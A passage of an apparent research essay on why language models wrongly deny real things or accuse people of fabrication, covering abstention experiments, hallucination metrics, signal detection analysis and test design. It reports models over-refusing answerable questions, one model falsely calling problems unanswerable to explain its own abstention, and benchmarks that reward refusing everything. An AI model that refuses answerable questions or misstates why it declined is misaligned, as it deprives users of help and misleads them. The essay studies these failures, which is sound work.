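A model may also learn to abstain when a prompt looks like the ones that called for abstention in training. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, with a prompt that stated a threshold of 0.75 and told them to abstain below it. The models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

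Without the option to abstain, these models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. With the extra line, they answered only about 9%, so they must have withheld many correct answers. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, so it was reasonable to abstain on them. But a model that used its confidence to decide whether to answer would have changed how often it answered when the threshold changed.

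*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect called abstention inflation. The researchers gave three commercial models logic problems whose answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding a random word instead had nearly the same effect. One model chose "Cerulean" and explained that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". On four-option multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

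The researchers then removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third of them. Much of their abstention may therefore have reflected real uncertainty. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, increased the effect in small models but made little difference in the largest models tested.

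Ling and colleagues also asked the models to choose whether they had abstained because they were unable to answer or because the problem was objectively unanswerable. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models said the problem was unanswerable. This is the closest result in these experiments to denial, because the models explained their own failure to answer with a false claim about the problem. The forced choice may have exaggerated this result, and calling a logic problem unanswerable is still very different from calling a document fake.

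### Invented concepts and rare real ones

Language models can have trouble telling obscure real things from invented ones. *PhantomBench*, released in June 2026, compared how models respond to invented concepts, rare real ones that appear at most 15 times in a large web corpus, and common real ones that appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, where models abstained more often on invented concepts, they also tended to abstain more often on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.777). The relationship with abstention on common concepts was much weaker (0.306).

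The correlation could be high even if a model abstained on 90% of invented concepts and only 50% of rare ones, as long as other models kept the same order. Some of the correlation also comes from question types that make every model more cautious. But the models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or asking for more context. On a scale from 0 (an identical mix of types) to 1 (no overlap), the median difference between invented and rare concepts was 0.09, compared with over 0.4 between either of these and common concepts.

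The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Their good results may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to answer. A developer who judged them only on invented concepts would not notice this.

Training a model to reject invented reports risks making it also reject a real but little-known technical report that someone cites. An abstention would do little harm unless the model or its user took it as evidence that the report is fake. Web search can help by finding the report, but *PhantomBench* warns that searches in languages other than English may return too little and make models abstain on things that exist.

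### A simple model of skewed training data

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether references are real, and 80% of the unfamiliar ones in the training data are invented. If the model can't tell unfamiliar real references from invented ones, its best rule is to reject everything unfamiliar, which will be right 80% of the time. If each correct verdict earns one point and each wrong one loses a point, this rule earns an average of 0.6 points per unfamiliar reference.

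Now suppose people use the model in a setting where only 5% of unfamiliar references are invented. The same rule is right 5% of the time and loses an average of 0.9 points per reference. Of every 1,000 rejections, 950 are false accusations. The model is no worse at telling real references from invented ones, but the rule doesn't account for invented references being rarer in this setting.

A model that can partly tell real references from invented ones would make fewer mistakes, but the training data would still bias it. Suppose a reference has details that are twice as common in real references as in invented ones. If the model starts from the training odds of 4 to 1 that the reference is invented, it should lower them to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If it starts from the correct odds of 1 to 19, it should lower them to 1 to 38, a chance of less than 3%. A model with the training odds would need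 details more than four times as common in real references before it accepted one as real.

Hallucination tests tend to contain many invented items because they are designed to catch models that treat such items as real. A developer who built training data the same way could easily create this skew. Outsiders can't see how common the skew is in the data for commercial models. After fine-tuning in which all the cancer questions had false premises, the small model learned to challenge every true-premise question about cancer, which shows that skewed data can have this kind of effect.

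### Whether abstention leads to denial

The experiments on refusal tuning and reinforcement learning show that training can make a model decline more questions it could answer, but not that it makes the model more likely to deny that something exists or accuse someone of fabrication. The model would have to learn something further to do that. All the subjects in Cheang and colleagues' questions were real, so "this person does not exist" would always have been wrong, while "I don't know" would have been better than the model's own answer about 95% of the time for the least viewed subjects. Good training data would therefore reward "I don't know" and penalize the false denial.

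Two training shortcuts could blur the difference between "I don't know" and "there is no such thing". Developers may use denials as the correct response to invented items, which trains the model to say that unfamiliar things don't exist. Or the grader may give both replies the same credit. *PhantomBench* has no separate category for denials, so it can't show which reply becomes more common when a model abstains more.

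Researchers could test the effect directly by fine-tuning several copies of one model on the same number of unfamiliar items while varying the share that are invented, perhaps from 5% to 80%. They would train half of the copies to respond to invented items with "I don't know" and the other half with "this does not exist". They would then ask every copy about rare real papers and recent events, and count answers, abstentions, denials and accusations separately. If the illustration is right, false denials should rise with the share of invented items. If they rise even in the copies trained to say "I don't know", then training in abstention can itself lead to denial. If they rise only in the other copies, developers could avoid the problem by choosing better responses for the training data.

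### Other possible causes of excess doubt

Training models to resist pressure from users could have a similar effect. Models often give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, a habit known as sycophancy that developers try to train out. In the training data for *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the answer that the user prefers is always wrong. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which covers models that process audio, used 5,000 training examples, 3,750 of which taught the model to resist misleading feedback. This data is skewed too, so a model can do well on it by distrusting whatever the user suggests.

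There is direct evidence of this side effect. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user tentatively suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method accepted between 65% and 80%, so resisting bad suggestions needn't mean rejecting so many good ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the trade-off was common but varied between models and tasks. Its results suggest that giving in to pressure and responding to real evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network.

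*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) generates arguments for testing sycophancy and invents the supporting citation even when the user's answer is correct. A model trained on similar data could learn that sources supplied by users are fake whether or not the user is right. This could explain why a chatbot would dismiss a user's documents as well as their opinions.

Training against deceptive instructions, or on many invented test scenarios, might also produce too much doubt, and users have proposed both to explain Gemini 3's disbelief about the date. Experiments with invented training documents give this idea little support so far. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained copies of a small model on documents that presented a false fact as true. They then measured the average probability that the models gave to 24 real names being real,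 and subtracted the average for 24 invented names. The difference fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The models still rated the real names as real, but gave the invented names a higher probability than before. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls this loss of separation "reality drift". Scenarios that reward a model for spotting inventions might instead make it doubt real things, but these experiments didn't test that.

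These causes should lead to different behaviour. A model that distrusts anything unfamiliar should doubt an obscure paper whoever mentions it. One that distrusts users should doubt the paper when a user cites it but accept it when its own search finds it. One that suspects a test should doubt even the search results. Researchers could tell the causes apart by presenting the same real document in these different ways, although more than one cause may affect the same model.

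### Models still believe too much

Many current models are poor at rejecting invented concepts, which suggests that training against hallucination has not made them doubt too much in general. In *PhantomBench*, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash explained the meaning of invented terms 41.6% of the time. Two earlier versions, 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, did so 33% and 37% of the time, so this series shows no sign of growing doubt. The models were answering without web search, and they often abstain instead when they have it. Models also rarely challenge true-premise questions when the facts are familiar, which is further evidence against a general excess of doubt.

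Commercial pressure also discourages excessive abstention. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate an AI system's correct answers, hallucinations and refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers but preferred hallucinations to refusals, even though they recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate. A company that trains its models on user ratings will therefore tend to reward confident answers.

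A model can accept false claims too readily in one situation and reject true ones too readily in another. When asked whether an invented term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash said yes only 6.3% of the time. That question invites doubt, whereas asking what a term means assumes that it exists. People who use a chatbot to check a suspicious reference usually ask whether it exists, and the published results don't show how often this model would reject a rare but real term when asked that way.

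## How to measure the balance between missed fabrications and false accusations

Measuring the balance requires testing a model on both invented and real terms, because it could get a perfect score on invented terms alone by rejecting everything, or on real terms alone by accepting everything. The combined score must reward neither habit.

### What a low hallucination rate can hide

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on the factual knowledge test AA-Omniscience in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The results page for the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra got 59% of the questions wrong. At its release, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of them correctly. Jackson,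 Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This formula excludes fully correct answers. The rate is a useful measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

Some small models come close to doing that. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model about small enough to run on a phone. It declines the vast majority of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), and its other scores imply that it answers at most about 1% of them correctly.

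The table compares the larger MiniCPM5-2B with Claude, a leading model of the time, and with a hypothetical model that always refuses. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and the firm's note on MiniCPM5-2B (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The shares of wrong answers and Claude's hallucination rate were calculated from the published scores and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

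| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong only slightly more often than MiniCPM5-2B and right eight times as often, but its hallucination rate was more than three times as high. This is because the rate's denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so each wrong answer raises the rate more for a model that knows more.

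Artificial Analysis publishes two other scores that offset this problem. The first is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. The second, in the last column, is now called the Net Score. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. A model that refused every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it 4th of the 36 models they first tested, though no real model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

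Artificial Analysis combines the scores differently in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%. A model that refused everything would get 5 of these 15 points. The weighting can also reward too much caution in a capable model. Suppose a model is certain of half the answers and 90% sure of each of the others. If it answers everything, it gets 95% right, but the rest are all wrong rather than withheld, so its hallucination rate is 100% and it scores 9.5 points. If it withholds every answer it isn't certain of, it gets only 50% right but scores 10 points. Answering everything would score higher on the Net Score, by 90 to 50.

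Looking at accuracy and the hallucination rate together avoids most of these problems. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy didn't fall as a result. The newer model had therefore become better at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. If accuracy had also fallen sharply, the model might only have become less likely to answer.

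None of these scores measures false accusations. AA-Omniscience contains no fabricated items, and its grader sorts replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. If a model denied that a real court case existed, the grader would presumably mark the reply incorrect, just as it would if the model named the wrong case.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work and was later applied by psychologists to human judgment, separates a judge's ability to spot fabrications from its readiness to accuse. The theory assumes that how fake each item seems to the judge can be expressed as a number. The numbers for genuine items form a bell curve, and those for fabricated items form another of the same width but with a higher average. The judge calls an item fabricated if its number is above a certain threshold.

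Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the line, measured from the point halfway between the averages. If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

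With this sign convention, a negative *c* means the judge leans toward labeling items "fabricated", and a positive *c* means it leans toward "genuine". At zero, it makes both errors at the same rate. Studies that treat "genuine" as the target report *c* with the opposite sign, so readers should check the convention before comparing figures.

Two models from the Syn-QA2 fact-checking test described earlier show why both numbers are needed. When judging isolated assumptions without documents, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each recognised 277 of 300 false ones, or 92.3%. But Gemini rejected 26% of the true assumptions, and Qwen rejected 74%. Since z(0.923) is 1.43, z(0.26) is −0.64 and z(0.74) is 0.64:

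| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 26% | 1.43 + 0.64 = 2.1 | −½ × (1.43 − 0.64) = −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 74% | 1.43 − 0.64 = 0.8 | −½ × (1.43 + 0.64) = −1.0 |

Qwen matches Gemini's detection rate only because it labels almost everything "false". With 300 items of each kind, the margin of error on each *d′* is about 0.3, so the difference in sensitivity is far too big to be due to chance.

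Wang and colleagues found that 13% of questions in real conversations had false premises. At that base rate, Bayes' rule implies that about 65% of Gemini's "false" verdicts and 84% of Qwen's would be wrong. These figures are illustrative because the 13% refers to whole questions, while the checkers judged single assumptions. Other collections of naturally occurring questions have higher base rates, such as 25% in CREPE. At that rate, 46% of Gemini's "false" verdicts and 71% of Qwen's would be wrong.

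Out of 1,000 assumptions at the 13% base rate, Gemini would make about 236 errors, almost all of them false accusations. A checker that accepted everything would make 130. Gemini does badly because of its criterion, and a better one would make it useful. If the bell-curve model holds and the two errors are equally bad, its best *c* would be about 0.9. It would then catch only 55% of false assumptions but reject just 2.5% of true ones, making about 81 errors in total. Qwen's sensitivity is too low for any criterion to help much. Even with its best one, it would make about 129 errors, one fewer than accepting everything.

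The same calculation can reveal what a change of method does. Applied to the earlier results for Gemini's full answers on Syn-QA2, it gives:

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 76% | 8% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Extract and check | 93% | 27% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| FP Identification | 88% | 50% | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Extracting and checking the assumptions left Gemini's sensitivity where it was but made it more likely to object. FP Identification, in which the model is asked directly whether the question contains a false assumption, made it worse at telling true assumptions from false ones. On the search queries of (QA)², sensitivity fell from 3.0 with plain answering to 2.6 with extraction and 0.8 with FP Identification. So the trade-off Wang and colleagues describe is partly a shift of criterion, which a developer might reverse by asking for stronger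 evidence, and partly a loss of the ability to tell true from false.

These estimates depend on the bell curves having the same width, which researchers can't confirm from one pair of rates. If a system outputs a score, they can move the threshold and see whether *d′* stays constant. The formulas also fail for a detector that makes no errors, because *z* of 0% is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of errors and 1 to the total number of items before calculating.

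### What each error costs

Sensitivity describes the judge, but the right criterion depends on what happens after a verdict. Write *p* for the probability that an item is fabricated, C_FA for the cost of a false accusation and C_MF for the cost of a missed fabrication. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and letting the item pass has an expected cost of p × C_MF. Accusing is the cheaper choice only when

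p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_MF)

The threshold for making an accusation depends only on how harmful a false accusation is relative to a missed fabrication. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The penalty rule for training models has the same form, with a wrong answer in place of a false accusation.

Suppose a university considers expelling an honest student 99 times as bad as letting one machine-written essay pass. It should then expel a student only if the essay is at least 99% likely to be machine-written. A flag from a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones isn't enough by itself. Even if 10% of essays are machine-written, its flags are only 91% likely to be right. To reach 99%, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. If only 1% of essays are machine-written, the rate would have to be below 0.01%, which nobody has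 shown for any detector.

A spam filter can act on much weaker evidence. If it moves messages to a junk folder, where the owner can still find them, hiding one genuine message might be as bad as letting four spam messages through. The filter should then hide a message if the probability that it is spam is above 80%. If half of all incoming mail is spam, a word that appears four times as often in spam as in genuine mail is enough to reach that threshold. A filter that deleted messages permanently would need a higher threshold, even with the same evidence.

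For a citation check, the threshold may be very low. If a flag only makes an editor spend five minutes looking up the reference, and an invented reference that gets into print takes 95 minutes to correct, the threshold is 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. Of the 49 references flagged in İlter's first pass, 10% were invented, so all of them were worth checking. Of the 277 partial matches, only 3% were invented, so at this threshold the editor should skip them and accept missing eight invented references. If a flag led directly to rejecting the paper and barring its authors, the harms would be more like those of expulsion.

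In many cases, a third option is to investigate. Suppose an inquiry always finds the truth but does 1 unit of harm, while a missed fabrication does 10 and a wrongful expulsion 990. Investigating is then better than dropping the matter if the probability of fabrication, *p*, is above 1/10, and better than expelling at once if *p* is below 989/990, or about 99.9%. Nearly every flag from a decent detector falls between these limits. Real inquiries make mistakes too, which narrows the range.

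The people who choose the threshold often don't bear the harm from both errors. A university bears much of the harm from undetected cheating, which lowers the value of its degrees, while a wrongly accused student bears most of the harm from a false finding. The vendor that sets a detector's default threshold knows less than the school does about how the school will respond to a flag. Both the university and the vendor have reason to undervalue the harm to the accused. But students can't be left to decide how to weigh the two errors either, since those who cheat would benefit from a very high threshold that harms classmates who don't.

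Legal standards of proof set the ratio publicly. Preponderance of evidence, which Adelphi's conduct code required, is a 50% threshold, so it treats a false finding as no worse than a missed offence. That is reasonable when the penalty is a compulsory workshop but hard to defend when it is expulsion. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would put the threshold at 10/11, or 91%. A university could agree on a ratio for each penalty with its staff and students, and publish it before any case arises. People would disagree about the numbers, but at present the choice is hidden in a software setting.

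The cost rule also needs a trustworthy value of *p*, which depends on a base rate that schools rarely know. Another problem is that an honest student's risk of being convicted depends on what classmates do. In a course where cheating is common, *p* is higher for every essay, so the rule requires less evidence to convict a student than it would elsewhere.

### Setting a maximum false-positive rate first

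An alternative, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to set the highest acceptable false-positive rate and then catch as many fabrications as that limit allows. This doesn't require knowing the base rate or assigning a weight to each type of error. Every honest person's risk of being falsely accused stays within the same limit however many others cheat, provided that the limit holds for their kind of writing.

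The two fact-checkers, Gemini and Qwen, looked identical when their detection rates were compared without regard to false accusations. But if the bell-curve model applied to them, a 1% limit on the false accusation rate would leave Gemini with a detection rate of about 40% and Qwen with 6%. At a 0.1% limit, the detection rates would be about 15% and 1%.

A limit on the false-flag rate per item can still be too high for a person who is judged many times. If errors are independent, keeping a student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once over forty essays below 5% requires a limit of about 0.13% per essay.

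Limiting false positives also doesn't determine what share of flags are right, because that still depends on the base rate. An institution that adopts a limit therefore needs the cost rule, or something like it, to decide what a flag should lead to. The limit works best as a minimum standard for a system to meet before anyone considers its benefits.

### How many genuine items a test needs

Showing that a false-positive rate is very low takes many genuine items, and fabricated ones don't help. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false flags among *n* independent genuine items is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r* after seeing no false flags, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/r items. The table gives the number of genuine items needed for each number of false flags.

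| Wrong flags found | To show a rate below 1% | To show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

Pangram made no errors on 2,993 human-written texts across four tests, which is almost exactly enough to support a claimed false-accusation rate of 0.1%. None of the four tests was large enough alone. Syn-QA2's 300 true assumptions are just enough to support a claimed rate of 1%, but only for a checker that accepts all of them.

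These are minimum sizes, and a good system can easily fail a test this small. A detector with a true wrong-flag rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 items. With 2,000 items, the test could allow up to 12 wrong flags and still show a rate below 1%, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time.

Repeated items from one source add less information than items from different sources. In RPCBench, the test of recommendation requests, the 4,400 answers to valid requests came from 11 models responding to the same 400 requests, so the sample for any one model is 400. The same problem arises when a test includes several essays by each student. If it uses 3,000 essays, ten from each of 300 students, and the correlation between false flags on the same student's essays is 0.2, the essays provide about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or roughly 1,070, independent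 ones.

Each group of writers also needs its own sample. If a detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues used, this would show only that its false positive rate for such essays was below about 3%. A vendor would need about 15,000 texts to show a rate below 0.1% for each of five groups.

Errors in the test itself matter at these rates. If one in 200 of the supposedly genuine essays was machine-written, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Automatic graders add more errors. Chen and colleagues report that two people who scored 500 replies in RPCBench agreed with the combined verdict of three language models 82.6% of the time. That figure covers several scores, some with three levels, so the graders may be better at the simple question of whether a reply criticised the request. But a rate of half a percent is hard to trust unless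 people read the replies behind it. They could correct the estimate by checking all the replies marked as accusations and a random sample of the rest.

Finally, the developer should choose the threshold on one set of items and measure the error rates on another. A threshold set just high enough to avoid falsely flagging any of 300 human-written essays will, on average, falsely flag about one of the next 300 of the same kind.

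### What a sound test set contains

A good test pairs each fabricated item with a genuine one that differs from it as little as possible. Without such pairs, a system can succeed by learning an irrelevant difference, like the non-breaking spaces in the Czech schoolchildren's essays. Syn-QA2 creates its pairs by swapping one name in a true question. For RPCBench, one language model wrote a valid request and then introduced a single flaw, and a model from another company reviewed the result. Jabarian and Imas's test of AI-writing detectors also used matched passages.

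Systems can also be scored on whole pairs, passing a pair only if they reject the fabricated item and accept the genuine one. Rejecting everything or accepting everything then scores 0%, and tossing a coin for each item scores 25% on average. Given their rates on Syn-QA2, Gemini must have passed between 66% and 74% of the pairs. Despite its 92.3% detection rate, Qwen must have passed only between 18% and 26%, at best about the same as tossing a coin.

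Including pairs in a benchmark isn't enough if the main results cover only one item from each pair. RPCBench's headline scores cover 4,623 flawed requests and no valid ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, detected 60% of the flawed requests, but a model that criticised every request would have detected 100%. The valid requests appear only in the separate check on 400 pairs. Some benchmarks consist only of questions with false premises, which is partly why Wang and colleagues had to leave several out.

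The genuine items should include rare, surprising and recent ones, which systems are most likely to reject. Almost any model will have a low false-positive rate on a test of well-known facts. *PhantomBench* includes rare real concepts, and Syn-QA2 covers many obscure people and works. For recent events, the news audit by Suzgun and colleagues used stories published the same day. AA-Omniscience has little coverage of recent events, since fewer than 2% of the questions in its first version depended on information from 2025. None of these tests selects real events for being hard to believe, which made the capture of Maduro such a difficult case. Researchers could ask people to rate the plausibility of headlines before they learn which are true, then keep the true ones with the lowest ratings.

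Recent test items also go out of date. A story from after one model's knowledge cutoff will be in the next model's training data, so someone has to keep collecting new ones. For testing AI-writing detectors, text from before ChatGPT is certain to be human-written, but people's style may have changed since then. Essays written under supervision would be recent and known to be human-written, though they differ from work done at home.

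The grader should then record whether the system accepted the item, abstained, denied that it exists or accused someone of inventing it. *DeclineCraft* separates abstention from denial, but *PhantomBench* doesn't. RPCBench records how a model responds to a flaw it has detected, for example by correcting the user or asking for clarification, but its headline figures report this only for flawed requests. No test described here counts accusations separately. Recording all four outcomes would show whether training that raises the abstention rate also produces more denials, and it would keep a large number of refusals from obscuring a system's false accusations.

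A question's wording can shift the criterion, so each item should be asked in more than one way. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, accepted far more invented terms when asked what they meant than when asked whether they existed. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the answer options change order or wording, or when the question is negated. The same method would suit tests of fabrication judgments. If a model calls a reference real when asked "Is this real?" and invented when asked "Is this invented?", it is agreeing with the question, so neither verdict is evidence about the reference.

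Tests of AI-writing detectors should break down false-positive rates by factors such as the writer's first language, disability and age, and the text's genre. Among recent tests, the admissions study by Isley and colleagues comes closest, because it includes separate comparisons for international applicants. Most others have too few texts, or too little information about the writers, to show much about differences between groups.

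A realistic base rate is the hardest condition to combine with the others. İlter's audit has one, because it covers the reference lists of real papers, but it contains only 13 invented references, so the detection rate of 38% could be anywhere from about 14% to 68%. Researchers can measure the detection and false accusation rates much more precisely on a test with equal numbers of genuine and fabricated items, then estimate the base rate from a random sample of real use and combine the three with Bayes' rule. This gives the right answer only if the test's genuine items resemble the ones people submit. Researchers should also show the model each item in a new conversation, since a long run of fakes might make it more likely to call later items fabricated.

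## Ways to reduce false accusations without missing more fabrications

The simplest way to reduce false accusations is to raise the threshold for a flag, but this usually lets more fabrications through. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a study of Kazakh text, set several detectors that need no training examples to flag 1% of a sample of human writing. The detectors flagged a similar share of new human passages, between 0.6% and 1.4%, but missed much of the machine-written text.

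Adjusting the threshold helps even less with AI-edited writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for mathematical papers and also tests it on peer reviews. The detector flagged no purely human reviews and nearly all model-written ones, but it often flagged human reviews that a model had only polished. When the researchers tightened the threshold until it flagged none of the polished reviews, it caught far fewer of the model-written ones. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, it still flagged about 80% of recent abstracts that AI had improved, while the share of AI rewrites it missed rose from 10.5% to 13.8%.

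A remedy that reduces both errors therefore has to change how the system reaches its verdict, or what people do with the verdict afterwards.

### Separating suspicion from the verdict

False claims often share persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear or hints of a cover-up, but true claims can use them too. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can learn these tactics without doubting every claim that uses them. They first had GPT-4o list the tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages, and sorted the results into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Fear, conspiracy theories and invented information tended to appear together.

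They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true claims about the same events. The events all happened after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff. The model answered as 50 simulated Americans, rating how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. In some runs, it first read a briefing on the tactics and had to name any it saw before rating the claim. Some runs also included a reminder that a tactic "describes how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true", with an instruction to judge plausibility separately from style. The table shows how much higher the model rated true claims than false ones.

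| Briefing | Gap between average ratings of true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Request to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
| Tactics only | 1.61 |
| Tactics and reminder | 2.06 |

With the full briefing, the model's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and its average rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one rose from 68% to between 81% and 82% once it knew the tactics, with or without the reminder. Knowing the tactics therefore improved this model's ability to tell true claims from false ones, while adding the reminder mostly made it rate claims more decisively.

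Gemini 2.5 Flash needed the reminder to benefit from the tactics. The researchers scored it on claims it said it had no factual basis to judge. Learning the tactics without the reminder lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but didn't lower its ratings of false ones, so the gap between them halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. Giving a model only a list of warning signs can therefore make it worse at telling true claims from false ones. Gemini 3 may have made a mistake similar to Flash's when it found "dead giveaways" in genuine images.

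Guo and colleagues also randomly assigned the five briefings to 749 American adults, who rated 20 claims each. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, so the briefings didn't make people more cynical. The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points, but this wasn't statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected their answers. Of the people who had to study the tactics, 15% dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups.

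The results for models may also be too optimistic because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The models may partly have learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes falsehoods. The claims covered only eight events. The same knowledge also helps people who spread misinformation. When GPT-4o used the tactics to write false claims, simulated readers without a briefing rated them 2.94 on average, up from 2.68. The full briefing more than cancelled this increase.

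The experiment didn't cover references or essays. A similar reminder for a reference checker might be that an odd journal name is a reason to look the reference up but doesn't predict whether the search will succeed.

### Searching before denying

A search can often settle whether a dubious claim is true. Chatbots' routers decide whether to search based on the question, but a rule could instead require a search whenever the drafted answer tells a user that something doesn't exist or didn't happen. Such denials are probably a small share of all answers, so the rule should add relatively few searches. It would have required a search before ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, however the router had classified the question. The rule could exempt denials that no new information would change, such as a denial that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother.

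Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model's published system prompt, already requires Claude to look up the product label before giving a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. Anthropic says this is because a small error can seriously harm an infant. An accusation of forgery or cheating can also do serious harm, which would justify a similar rule.

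An empty search is stronger evidence of fabrication when the index is more complete. Suppose 5% of the unfamiliar references that people submit are invented, and the index contains no invented ones. If the index lists 99% of the real ones, a reference missing from it is 84% likely to be invented. If it lists only 80% of them, the probability is 21%. Articles in major journals may be close to the first case, but theses, technical reports and works in poorly indexed languages are more like the second.

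A search can also mislead when it finds something. A chatbot that relied on Google Scholar would have accepted the nonexistent ACL paper listed there as real. In the first minutes after a surprising event, the web may contain rumours and fake pictures but no reliable report. Compulsory search should prevent most denials of widely reported events, but it will help less with rare works and breaking news.

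### What developers tell models about recent events

Anthropic instructs Claude to abstain from judging recent claims when it can't search. According to the Opus 5 prompt of November 2026, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the same rule with a cutoff of June. In that document, Anthropic also instructs Claude to admit when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact it gives, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one.

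Besides the general rule, Anthropic adds notices about particular events. In June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models for nearly three weeks to comply with US export controls. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends before then, so its prompt describes the suspension and adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". The programmer Simon Willison describes an earlier example, in which the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president. Without that line, the model would have denied it, because its training data were out of date and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose knowledge extended to January 2026. Such notices can only help with events that the company thinks to include.

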